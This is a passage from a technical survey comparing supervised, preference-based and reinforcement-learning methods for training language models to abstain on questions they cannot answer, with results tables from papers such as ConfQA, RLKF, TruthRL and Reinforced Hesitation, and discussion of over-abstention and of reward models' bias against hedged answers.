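The confidence versions beat Absolute by 11 to 13 points on prudence, although all three sorted the questions the same way and used the same abstention targets. Telling the model how often it was right on *known* questions seems to have helped it recognise unknown ones. The Multisample result is harder to interpret because that method also changes the threshold by dropping the one-in-ten cut-off.

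The difference was larger on 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, whose answers the model could not know. Absolute abstained on 34% of them, while the version with numerical confidence abstained on 87%. Yang and colleagues did not check whether the stated percentages were accurate, so "90% confident" may not mean a 90% chance of being correct.

Training had little effect on other tasks. GPT-4 rated the untrained model's helpfulness on requests such as summaries and creative writing at 8.62 out of 10, and the two trained versions tested this way at 8.61 and 8.56.

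### ConfQA

*ConfRAG* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied the replacement format to a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B from 2024. The method, called ConfQA, needs only 3,000 questions about simple facts in the DBpedia database, split equally among popular, less popular and obscure entities.

The model answered each question once, and a larger Llama model compared the answer with the label. If the answer was correct, the training target was the labelled answer; otherwise, it was "I am unsure about the answer". Training took one pass at a very low learning rate, and longer training led to overfitting. Every training prompt included the instruction "answer only if you are confident".

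The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, and the rest are abstentions. The IMDb questions are about films, while CRAG mixes simple questions with ones that require reasoning.

| Test | Untrained | ConfQA with the prompt | ConfQA without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 52.0 / 26.0 | 31.5 / 5.2 | 49.9 / 17.5 |
| IMDb | 44.8 / 21.0 | 32.5 / 4.2 | 43.0 / 16.0 |
| SimpleQA | 20.0 / 35.9 | 4.9 / 2.1 | 17.3 / 26.8 |
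| CRAG | 58.7 / 25.7 | 39.4 / 4.4 | 57.0 / 23.4 |

With the prompt, ConfQA cut wrong answers to about 5% or less on all four tests, but it also lost many right ones. On DBpedia, right answers fell by 20.5 points and wrong ones by 20.8, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about as much harm as a right one does good. The result was better on SimpleQA, where right answers fell by 15.1 points and wrong ones by 33.8. Dropping the prompt after training kept nearly all the right answers on DBpedia and still removed a third of the wrong ones.

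Huang and colleagues also trained a version with the correct answer as the target for every question. With the same prompt at test time, wrong answers on DBpedia rose from 26.2% before training to 49.2%, and on SimpleQA from 35.2% to 68.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on a few thousand facts largely undid the model's existing tendency to abstain. Kang's and Gekhman's groups found the same effect in earlier models.

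The choice of training questions mattered too. When trained on MMLU questions instead of DBpedia facts, the model abstained on 90% of the DBpedia test and got only 8% right. Huang and colleagues suspect that MMLU's mix of tasks lowered the model's confidence in general.

The ConfQA paper also reports results for R-Tuning retrained on DBpedia. R-Tuning answered 24.5% of questions correctly and 7.7% incorrectly, worse than ConfQA on both measures. The paper suggests that the labelled answers to unknown questions may confuse the model. But R-Tuning also used a different prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target format.

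Over-abstention does less harm if the system can look up the answer. Huang and colleagues connected ConfQA to a search system that supplied the answer whenever the model was unsure. On CRAG, the combination answered 62.3% of questions correctly, against 61.1% when the system always searched, and cut the median response time from 1.9 to 1.3 seconds.

### A token for "I don't know"

In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) train a model to abstain using ordinary text instead of question-answer pairs. They add one token, IDK, to the model's vocabulary and continue pre-training, treating the next token in the text as the correct answer.

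In ordinary pre-training, the target puts all the probability on the correct next token. Cohen and colleagues move a share λ of it to IDK when the model's top prediction is wrong:

λ = ½ × (1 − *P*(correct token)/*P*(most probable token)).

Suppose after "Paris is the capital of", the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.6 and "France" 0.3. Then λ = ½ × (1 − 0.3/0.6) = 0.25, so the target is 75% "France" and 25% IDK. If "France" is already the top prediction, λ is 0 and the loss includes an extra term, −ln(1 − *P*(IDK)), which discourages needless use of IDK. The factor of ½ keeps IDK's share of the target from exceeding the correct token's.

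The researchers trained Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, on a billion tokens and tested it on questions rewritten as sentences to complete. On TriviaQA, right answers stayed at 52.0%, while wrong answers fell from 48.0% to about 20%. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, wrong answers fell from 64.5% to about 6%, but right answers also fell, from 35.5% to 20.5%. Training on the same text with the ordinary loss changed almost nothing, so the gain came from the new loss rather than extra knowledge.

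A version of semantic entropy applied to the untrained model did nearly as well on TriviaQA, with 52.5% right and 24% wrong, but it required sampling several answers to every question. The token avoids this repeated sampling but needs much more training than R-Tuning or ConfQA.

A model can also be uncertain about the next word without lacking any fact, because many sentences have several reasonable continuations. Cohen and colleagues suggest applying the loss only to words such as names. Without the ½ limit and the extra term, the model learned to predict IDK almost everywhere. Training also failed for two very small models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, even with both safeguards.

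### Why supervised training causes over-abstention

Zhu and colleagues trace over-abstention to the two conflicts described earlier. The first is between questions that look alike to the model but have opposite targets. The model cannot fit both targets well, so it divides its probability between answering and abstaining. A fixed abstention phrase then has an advantage because the probability of answering is split among different answers. If the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 40% and each of two possible answers 30%, it will abstain under greedy decoding even though answering is more likely overall.

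The second conflict, between fixed "I don't know" targets and knowledge that changes during training, seems to matter less for open-ended questions. On TriviaQA, the trial fine-tuning raised correctness on only 12% of the questions that Llama 3 8B Instruct had answered correctly less than half the time, compared with 69% of such questions on MMLU.

Their remedy, CRaFT, combines the two filters described earlier, one based on the trial and the other on how certain the answers are. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The first two columns are for models trained on MMLU and the last two for models trained on TriviaQA. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

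| Method | MMLU | ARC | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.8 / 33.1 | 80.6 / 19.5 | 66.8 / 33.2 | 40.3 / 59.7 |
| Prompt only | 50.0 / 17.0 | 65.3 / 14.4 | 53.9 / 20.8 | 31.1 / 38.6 |
| Sort by correctness only | 63.9 / 21.6 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 17.2 / 25.6 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 | 74.1 / 12.7 | 43.5 / 10.9 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

CRaFT was supposed to reduce over-abstention, but on MMLU the model abstained on 37% of the questions after CRaFT and 15% after the simpler sort. Compared with the simpler sort, CRaFT reduced right answers by 10.6 points and wrong answers by 12.0 points. Zhu and colleagues report a large improvement, with a score of 34.0 for CRaFT and 20.4 for the simpler sort, because they set the penalty for a wrong answer at the untrained model's ratio of right to wrong answers, which is about 2 here. With a penalty of 1, the gain would be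 only 1.4 points.

On Natural Questions, the untrained model scored 5.0 when told it could say "I don't know", while CRaFT scored 0.4. On MMLU, each of the two filters improved the score on its own, and using both worked best. But on TriviaQA, filtering by certainty alone lowered the score from 18.8 to 12.8, while filtering by the trial alone raised it to 20.5.

### What to change when training goes wrong

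A developer will usually notice over-abstention as a drop in correct answers after training. To check whether this is the cause, the developer can force the model to answer the questions it declined. If many of those answers are correct, the model is over-abstaining. The developer can then train on fewer abstentions, lower the share of correct samples needed to count a question as known, or leave out questions near that cut-off. If the training used a cautious prompt, as in ConfQA, removing the prompt is the easiest change to try.

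If the forced answers are mostly wrong on questions the model used to get right, the training has damaged its recall, and changing the mix won't help much. Zhu and colleagues saw signs of this damage even without abstention targets. After ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave more wrong answers (38.1%, up from 33.2%) and fewer right ones. The natural changes to try are fewer passes, a lower learning rate, and using the model's own answers as targets.

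Sometimes the model behaves well on the training subjects but declines almost every question on other subjects. The ConfQA model did this after training on MMLU, and An and Xu's ParaRel-trained models tended to do it on TriviaQA. In that case, the developer should change the training questions to include some known questions from the subjects users will ask about.

If training barely reduces wrong answers, the developer should read some of them before retraining, because some may be abstentions counted as errors. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 Mistral 7B outputs that they had counted as wrong. In 16% of them, the model had abstained in words such as "unknown" instead of using the new abstention token.

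## Fine-tuning on preferences between answering and abstaining

Preference-based fine-tuning gives the model two responses to each question, with one marked as better, instead of a single response to imitate. Developers mark the correct answer as better than an abstention for known questions, and an abstention as better than a wrong answer for unknown ones.

In the earlier example, the model can correctly answer that Lion Air is based in Jakarta, so "Jakarta" is preferred to "I don't know". When asked where Blaine Willenborg was born, it gives the wrong answer, "New York", so "I don't know" is preferred.

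These pairs address over-abstention more directly than single targets do, because they include abstaining on a known question as the rejected response. Supervised training makes that abstention less likely only as a side effect of making the answer more likely.

Preference pairs also differ from supervised targets on questions the model answers correctly only some of the time. Under the all-ten rule, a question the model gets right nine times in ten counts as unknown. Training on the supervised target then teaches the model to abstain instead of giving its usual correct answer. The preference pair compares abstaining only with a wrong answer, so training on it discourages the correct answer less directly.

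Together, the two kinds of pair rank a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer. This ranking doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention, so it doesn't set a threshold for answering. That threshold depends on the rule for sorting questions into known and unknown, and on the mix of pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that direct preference optimization (DPO) moves probability towards responses that are more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Abstentions are chosen for unknown questions and rejected for known ones. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, a larger share of unknown questions should therefore make it abstain more on both.

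### The DPO loss

Let *x* be the question, *y*⁺ the better response and *y*⁻ the worse one. DPO compares the model being trained, π, with a frozen copy from before preference training, π₀. The log-ratio gap is

Δ = ln[π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − ln[π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)],

and the loss for the pair is

loss = −ln σ(βΔ), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The constant β sets how large the gap must become before the loss flattens. The table shows the calculation for the Willenborg pair, using invented probabilities.

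| Response | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" (better) | −9 | −1 | +8 |
| "New York" (worse) | −2 | −14 | −12 |

Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so Δ = 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. After training, Δ = 8 − (−12) = 20. With β = 0.1, the loss is −ln σ(2) = −ln 0.881 = 0.127. The probability of "I don't know" rises from about 0.01% to 37%, and the probability of "New York" falls from 14% to less than one in a million.

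*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) gives the gradient as proportional to β(1 − σ(βΔ)). This factor falls from 0.05 at the start of training to 0.012 when the gap Δ reaches 20, so a pair the model has learned is weighted about a quarter as heavily as it was at first.

Because the loss depends only on the gap, it would also be 0.127 if the log-probability of "I don't know" fell by 5 and that of "New York" fell by 25. The model would then rarely give either response, and the lost probability could go to another wrong city.

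Cheng and colleagues may have run into this problem, since their DPO model sometimes failed to reproduce the abstention sentence. Adding the ordinary supervised loss on the better response, with a weight of 0.01, raised their main score from 66.1% to 77.9%. Part of the gain may come from scoring, because they detected abstentions by looking for the exact sentence, so a reworded abstention would have counted as an error. When they sorted questions with a cut-off of 0.5 instead of 1, the extra loss lowered the score from 74.3% to 72.4%.

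### Five ways to use the same sort

Cheng and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of preference training with supervised training, in January 2024. They used Llama 2 Chat 7B and sorted the TriviaQA questions with the all-ten rule, which gave 78,899 questions for training, 8,763 for validation and 11,313 for testing. They then compared five methods:

- Prompting: an instruction to reply only "I don't know" when the model doesn't know the answer.
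- Supervised: fine-tuning on a single target per question.
- DPO: supervised training on half the questions, then one pass over pairs built from the other half, using responses sampled from the half-trained model.
- Best of ten: a reward model trained on pairs built the same way scores ten sampled responses to each test question, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.
- PPO: proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains the model to produce responses that score well with that reward model.

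Their main score, the truthful rate, is the share of questions that the model either answers correctly or, if the sort marks them unknown, declines to answer. It differs from Wei's truthfulness score. The table gives percentages of all questions, with an added row for always abstaining. The models were not trained on Natural Questions.

| Method | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: correct abstentions | TriviaQA: truthful | Natural Questions: right | Natural Questions: correct abstentions | Natural Questions: truthful |
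|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 | 19.8 | 41.7 | 61.5 |
| Supervised | 28.6 | 46.2 | 74.8 | 15.9 | 54.0 | 69.9 |
| DPO | 39.3 | 38.6 | 77.9 | 20.9 | 45.6 | 66.5 |
| Best of ten | 38.4 | 40.6 | 79.0 | 20.6 | 47.4 | 68.0 |
| PPO | 35.9 | 40.6 | 76.5 | 23.1 | 42.1 | 65.2 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 75.4 | 75.4 |

On TriviaQA, the DPO model's rate of right answers was 10.7 percentage points higher than the supervised model's, and its rate of correct abstentions was 7.6 points lower. The preference methods reduced over-abstention, as Cheng and colleagues hoped. But the truthful rate counts a needless abstention and a wrong answer as equally bad, so its rise doesn't show that DPO reduced wrong answers. The DPO model attempted more of the questions labeled unknown; those attempts made up 16.4% of the test, compared with 8.8% for the supervised model.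 Some of those answers were right, because the rule for labeling a question as known was so strict.

On Natural Questions, all three preference methods scored below supervised training. They made the model more willing to answer, which helps less when the model knows the answers to only a quarter of the questions. Always abstaining would have scored higher on this dataset than every method in the table, but this reflects how the truthful rate is defined more than how good the methods are.

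Cheng and colleagues also asked 8,857 questions about invented entities, which no model could know about. With prompting alone, the model abstained on 91.7% of them, and with PPO it abstained on 92.7%. Supervised training, DPO and best of ten all reached at least 98%.

Best of ten had the highest truthful rate on TriviaQA, but it needs ten responses and ten reward scores for every question. Cheng and colleagues also tried another supervised method, which lets developers adjust the model's caution without retraining. They combined training sets made with ten different cut-offs and put a matching confidence level in each prompt. At the most cautious level, this model had a truthful rate of 75.9% on TriviaQA and 72.3% on Natural Questions, but it gave fewer right answers than any method in the table except always abstaining.

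### A learned reward model

*Rejection Improves Reliability* describes reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), also from 2024. The researchers sampled several responses to each labelled question and built one of three kinds of pair:

- if every response was correct, a correct answer beats an abstention;
- if some were correct, a correct answer beats a wrong one;
- if none was correct, an abstention beats a wrong answer.

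Questions in the middle group therefore teach the reward model which answers are right, but not when to abstain. Cheng's method would put those questions in the unknown group.

They took a reward model already trained on ordinary helpfulness comparisons and continued training it on the new pairs. For each pair, the loss is −ln σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻), where *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the scores of the better and worse responses. They then used PPO to train Llama 2 Chat 7B to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for diverging too far from the original model.

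The paper's reliability score has the flaw described earlier, so the table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers instead. GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems, and training used no labels for them. The supervised model trained only on arithmetic.

| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no system prompt | 36.1 / 59.4 | 24.6 / 73.8 | 58.9 / 38.8 |
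| Untrained, cautious prompt | 24.1 / 31.0 | 10.4 / 35.7 | 42.4 / 36.3 |
| Supervised | 52.4 / 37.8 | 4.7 / 15.5 | – |
| PPO, fixed rewards | 27.6 / 32.4 | 8.6 / 40.4 | – |
| PPO, helpfulness reward | 27.4 / 40.9 | 17.4 / 57.1 | 51.7 / 36.7 |
| RLKF | 31.9 / 11.9 | 17.0 / 40.4 | 50.1 / 18.1 |

On TriviaQA, RLKF reduced right answers by 8.8 points and wrong answers by 20.7 points, compared with the untrained model without a prompt. That trade is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.43 of the credit for a right one. The arithmetic result looks even better, but arithmetic questions show their difficulty through clues such as the number of digits, which factual questions lack. After training, the model abstained less on addition and small numbers and answered only about a tenth of the multiplication problems.

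On arithmetic, RLKF beat PPO with fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but the two used different data. The reward model was trained on 10,000 arithmetic questions, and PPO used a separate set of 3,000.

The paper criticises the supervised model for declining almost everything on GSM8K. But if a wrong answer loses one point, that model does better than RLKF, scoring −10.8 per hundred questions compared with −23.4. Both do worse than a model that always abstains, which would score zero.

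### Building pairs from uncertainty

For the GSM8K questions, the RLKF researchers built preference pairs without labels. If more than half of the sampled responses gave the same answer, the researchers ranked answering above abstaining. Otherwise, they reversed the ranking.

The label-free pairs, built from agreement between samples, were useful mainly alongside labelled data. The researchers tested the reward model on GSM8K pairs built with labels, where guessing would rank 50% correctly. The model ranked 53.4% correctly after they added only the label-free pairs to the helpfulness data, 57.9% after they added only the labelled arithmetic pairs, and 67.1% after they added both. The researchers attribute the weak result from the label-free pairs alone to noise in those pairs.

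In *UAlign*, Xue, Mi and colleagues (2024) use uncertainty as an input instead of building preference pairs from it. They sample ten answers to each question and compute the share that are correct and the semantic entropy. They train two models to predict these figures from the question alone. A reward model takes both figures as input when it assesses whether an answer is correct, and they train the main model using PPO with the predicted figures in its prompt.

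The "confidence" figure in UAlign is accuracy against labels, and it contributes more to performance than semantic entropy, the other figure UAlign uses. With both figures, Llama 3 8B answered correctly or rightly declined an average of 43.7% of questions across the three training datasets. This share fell to 41.0% without confidence and rose slightly, to 44.3%, without semantic entropy. With Mistral 7B, removing either figure lowered performance, but removing confidence lowered it more. On TriviaQA, UAlign outperformed simply showing Llama an example in the prompt by only half a point.

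Uncertainty might also be used to choose which existing pairs to train on. *RA-DPO* (2026) tested this for detecting sexist posts, a task on which annotators often disagree. With GPT-4o, training on the 30% of pairs rated most reliable worked as well as training on all of them, but so did training on a random 30%. Disagreement was more useful for deciding when the finished model should abstain. Detecting sexist posts is a different task from answering factual questions, but the result is a good reason to include a random selection as a control.

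The table shows where labels enter training in each method.

| Method | Sorting questions | Choosing the two responses | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, DPO | yes | yes | – |
| Cheng and colleagues, best of ten and PPO | yes | yes | yes, through the pairs |
| RLKF, labelled questions | yes | yes | yes, through the pairs |
| RLKF, GSM8K questions | no | no | yes, through the arithmetic pairs |
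| UAlign | yes | – | yes |

The sorting errors that An and colleagues describe would carry over to preference pairs. A lucky guess would produce a pair that favours guessing over abstaining, and a correct answer rejected for its format would produce one that favours abstaining on a question the model knows the answer to.

Some preference pairs need no factual labels because the developer controls what the model lacks. In *The Reasoning Trap*, the preferred response is an honest abstention when the tools a task requires are missing, and correct tool use when they are available.

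### What ordinary preference data rewards

Most preference data comes from people comparing two responses for general quality. If those people mark down admissions of ignorance, ordinary preference training will discourage models from abstaining.

The most direct evidence of a bias against abstaining comes from the RLKF reward model when it had been trained only on helpfulness comparisons, before any of the new pairs. It scored the correct answer above an abstention in 95.0% of the GSM8K pairs where the model knew the answer. Where the model didn't know, it scored the abstention above a wrong answer in only 27.3% of pairs. On arithmetic, it scored the abstention higher in 49.9% of such pairs, no better than chance. The bias is therefore clear on GSM8K but absent on arithmetic, and both results come from a single 7-billion-parameter reward model.

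Studies of the comparisons themselves mostly concern hedged answers, such as "I think it's...", which still answer the question. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined four datasets used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so annotators were biased against doubt without favoring certainty. The reward model's average scores differed much more, at 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for confident ones and −1.86 for hedged ones.

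Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found a larger effect in the comparisons after controlling for length. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. On Reddit, a definitive answer raised it by 8 points. However, they removed questions with objectively correct answers, and the HH-RLHF category does not separate uncertainty from deflection. Their findings show what people like in advice and discussion, which may differ from what they want when they ask for a fact.

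Reward models show the bias on factual questions too. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that they favour responses with a high confidence score attached. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the top model in a prominent ranking, on general knowledge, reasoning and maths. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure". Hedging the correct answer reduced their accuracy at picking it by an average of 22.6%.

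Annotators may also penalise wrong answers too little. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) fitted a model to predict people's overall ratings from the errors in each response, and found that factual errors had a much lower weight than some other faults. Annotators who don't check the facts can't penalise a false answer for being false, but they can easily see that an abstention gives no information.

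*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators frequently disagree over responses that decline a request because of the model's limited capabilities. A dataset that keeps only the majority choice doesn't record that disagreement.

*Rejection Improves Reliability* notes that public preference datasets contain responses from many models, so even unbiased human comparisons in them can't show what one particular model knows. If the model being trained rarely abstains, comparisons between its own responses will contain few abstentions to reward. GPT-4o, from 2024, abstained on less than 1% of the paper's arithmetic questions and got 17.6% wrong. Some newer models abstain much more often, as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA.

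Developers can correct some of the bias in the reward model. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each reward model's internal representations that separates hedged from direct answers, and removed it. Each model then scored direct answers higher on questions where it had ranked the correct answer first, and hedged answers higher on the rest. The RLKF researchers added preference pairs to the training data. Their final reward model scored abstention above a wrong answer in 64.9% of the GSM8K pairs where the language model could not answer the question, up from 27.3%. But its success rate on questions the language model could answer fell from 95.0% to 70.6%.

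## Reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining

A reward function gives each outcome a number of points, so it specifies how much better one response is than another, whereas a preference pair only ranks them. Developers who train models to reason often give 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

### When only correct answers earn points

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect of this reward on four small open models from 2024. They used PPO to train the models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unsolvable problems, in which essential information is missing or contradictory. On UMWP, one set of these problems, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct abstained on 30% of the problems before training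 and 8% afterwards. The other three models abstained on 1% or less after training.

Shi and colleagues reversed this by replacing 10% of the training problems with unsolvable versions, on which only an abstention earned the point. After training, Qwen's abstention rate on UMWP was 85%. Its accuracy on GSM8K was also 85%, compared with 90% when it was trained without the unsolvable problems. The smallest model learned to abstain only when 30% of the problems were unsolvable.

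Qwen also abstained on 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, up from 9% when trained without the unsolvable problems. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. That goes beyond their evidence, because all the answerable questions in their tests were about maths, and a model that declined nearly every factual question, answerable or not, would get the same score.

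The same reward removes abstention on questions that do have answers. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on Natural Questions with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 32.5% of the test questions before training and on none afterwards. Its right answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, but its wrong answers also rose, from 44.5% to 63.0%. Llama 3.1 8B stopped abstaining too, but it had abstained on only 6% of the questions before training. Its right answers rose by more than that, from 38.7% to 56.3%, so its wrong answers fell.

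### How GRPO scores an abstention

Most recent work on this problem uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind An and Xu's confidence reward. For each question, the model generates a group of responses, and a grader gives each one a reward *r*. The algorithm then computes each response's advantage,

*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards).

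Training makes responses with a positive advantage *A* more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For each token, the algorithm maximises the smaller of *wA* and clip(*w*)*A*. Here *w* is the token's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the version that generated the response. Clipping keeps *w* close to 1, which limits how far one update can move the model. A further penalty discourages the model from drifting from its original version. It uses the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

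The table compares two rewards for a group that contains one abstention and one wrong answer. The two-valued reward gives −1 for anything except a correct answer. The ternary reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

| | Reward for abstaining | Reward for the wrong answer | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-valued reward | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
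| Ternary reward | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | +1 and −1 |

The two-valued reward scores the abstention and the wrong answer equally, so the model learns nothing from this group. If the group also contained a correct answer, both would get the same negative advantage. Training therefore makes abstaining less likely on some questions and never more likely. The ternary reward scores the abstention above the wrong answer, which makes abstaining more likely.

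In larger groups, the ternary reward gives abstentions a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. If one of eight responses is right, three are abstentions and four are wrong, the mean reward is −0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.70. The right answer then has an advantage of 1.98, each abstention 0.54 and each wrong answer −0.90. If four are right, three are abstentions and one is wrong, the mean is +0.375 and each abstention has an advantage of −0.54. The reward thus applies an answer threshold of 1/2 to each group, without anyone having to sort the questions beforehand.

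In the first example, abstaining has a positive advantage even though the group has one right answer along with four wrong ones. Training therefore doesn't always discourage abstention in groups with at least one correct response, contrary to Wei and colleagues' description.

### TruthRL

TruthRL is GRPO with the ternary reward. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on CRAG questions, with a larger language model as the grader. They tested both models on CRAG, Natural Questions, and two datasets whose questions require several facts, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. They ran every test closed-book and again with retrieved documents.

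The table gives the average percentages of right and wrong answers over the four sets. The rest are abstentions.

| Method | Llama, closed-book | Qwen, closed-book | Llama, with documents | Qwen, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1 / 53.1 | 22.7 / 61.4 | 37.7 / 54.1 | 38.6 / 46.5 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 | 9.8 / 11.3 | 40.1 / 48.8 | 37.7 / 35.6 |
| RLKF | 24.9 / 34.7 | 16.5 / 39.1 | 37.0 / 35.4 | 31.3 / 18.7 |
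| GRPO, two-valued reward | 36.7 / 63.3 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 47.9 / 50.1 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 / 20.5 | 18.6 / 12.9 | 44.4 / 18.8 | 37.6 / 14.6 |

On closed-book questions, TruthRL reduced the Llama model's right answers by about one point and its wrong answers by more than 32 points, a better trade-off than any supervised method described earlier achieved. With documents, it also increased the model's right answers. The two-valued reward still produced the most right answers in every column. Compared with that reward, TruthRL with documents produced 7.8 points fewer right answers and 28.9 points fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about 0.27 times the benefit of a right one.

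The comparison with R-Tuning is less clear. Wei and colleagues sorted R-Tuning's questions with their lenient one-in-256 rule, which would explain why it abstained so rarely on Llama with documents. On closed-book questions with Qwen, however, TruthRL gave almost twice as many right answers as R-Tuning and a similar share of wrong ones.

On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four datasets, TruthRL did not beat always abstaining, because both models gave more wrong answers than right ones in both conditions.

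Training on the model's current responses also seems to matter. When given documents, Llama had an average truthfulness score of −10.1 after ordinary DPO and 25.6 after TruthRL. When Wei and colleagues collected new preference pairs after each round of DPO, the score rose to 12.6 in the third round, then fell to −2.0 in the fourth.

Larger models gained less. On CRAG with documents, truthfulness rose by 31.9 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and by 10.9 points for Qwen2.5 32B, which started from a much higher score.

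#### How many points an abstention should earn

Wei and colleagues also trained the Llama model with rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining. By the formula given earlier, these rewards set the answer threshold at 1/4 and 3/4 instead of 1/2. The last column shows the score with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, calculated from their CRAG results.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness | Score with a penalty of 3 |
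|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a neutral reward for abstaining works best. But the truthfulness score is the same as the neutral reward, so a model trained on that reward should score highest. The positive reward is better for a user who wants answers only when they are at least 75% likely to be right.

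#### Labels fixed in advance

TruthRL became slightly less truthful when Wei and colleagues labeled questions as known or unknown before training and rewarded abstention on the unknown ones. The share of wrong answers hardly changed (18.8% and 18.9%), so the loss came from fewer right answers. But with the two-valued reward, the same labels raised average truthfulness from 4.5 to 11.7. The labels therefore seem useful mainly when the reward gives no other reason to abstain.

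#### The test on maths problems

The CRAG training included no maths, so GSM8K tests whether abstention carries over to maths, where it isn't needed. The Llama model without this training got 83.0% of the problems right and abstained on 0.7%. TruthRL got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%, while R-Tuning got only 2.4% right and abstained on 91.3%.

Supervised learning itself probably did not cause R-Tuning's failure. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on its own written reasoning, ending in either a correct answer or "I don't know", and it still got 79.5% right. Ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled answers cut accuracy to 16.3%. Training on bare answers may have taught the model to skip the working that maths problems need, with the resulting failure showing up as abstention under R-Tuning.

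### An adjustable penalty

TruthRL fixes the penalty for a wrong answer at 1. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) introduces Reinforced Hesitation, which lets developers choose the penalty. The method gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*L* for a wrong answer, and trains a separate model for each value of *L*. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5 4B on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition questions.

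| Penalty *L* | Answer threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 lowered the rate of wrong answers by 5.2 points and the rate of right answers by less than a point. About 1.4 of those 5.2 points came from fewer badly formatted responses, which the paper counts as wrong. The tradeoff was worse for later increases in the penalty. Raising it from 5 to 10 lowered the rate of right answers by 19 points and the rate of wrong answers by 2.5, a loss of about 7.6 right answers for each wrong one avoided.

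The models trained with different penalties suit different users. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored every model at every penalty, the model trained with the matching penalty scored highest at three of the five. At the other two, a model trained with a lower penalty scored higher by at most 0.01 points per question. They report the same trade-off on medical exam questions.

Training a single model to adjust to a penalty stated in the prompt worked less well. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. A model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five values, did slightly better than the adjustable one. The researchers suspect that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training.

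A system can also query separate models in sequence, starting with the most cautious and moving to the next whenever one abstains. Used this way, the four models trained with penalties of 10, 5, 2 and 1 got 88.5% of problems right and 6.9% wrong, with an average of 1.53 queries per problem. The model trained with no penalty got just as many right but 11.4% wrong.

These are reasoning problems, and a model may detect that it is stuck while working through one. A question about an obscure birthday gives it no such sign, so the trade-off could be worse on factual questions.

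### A reward that follows the knowledge boundary

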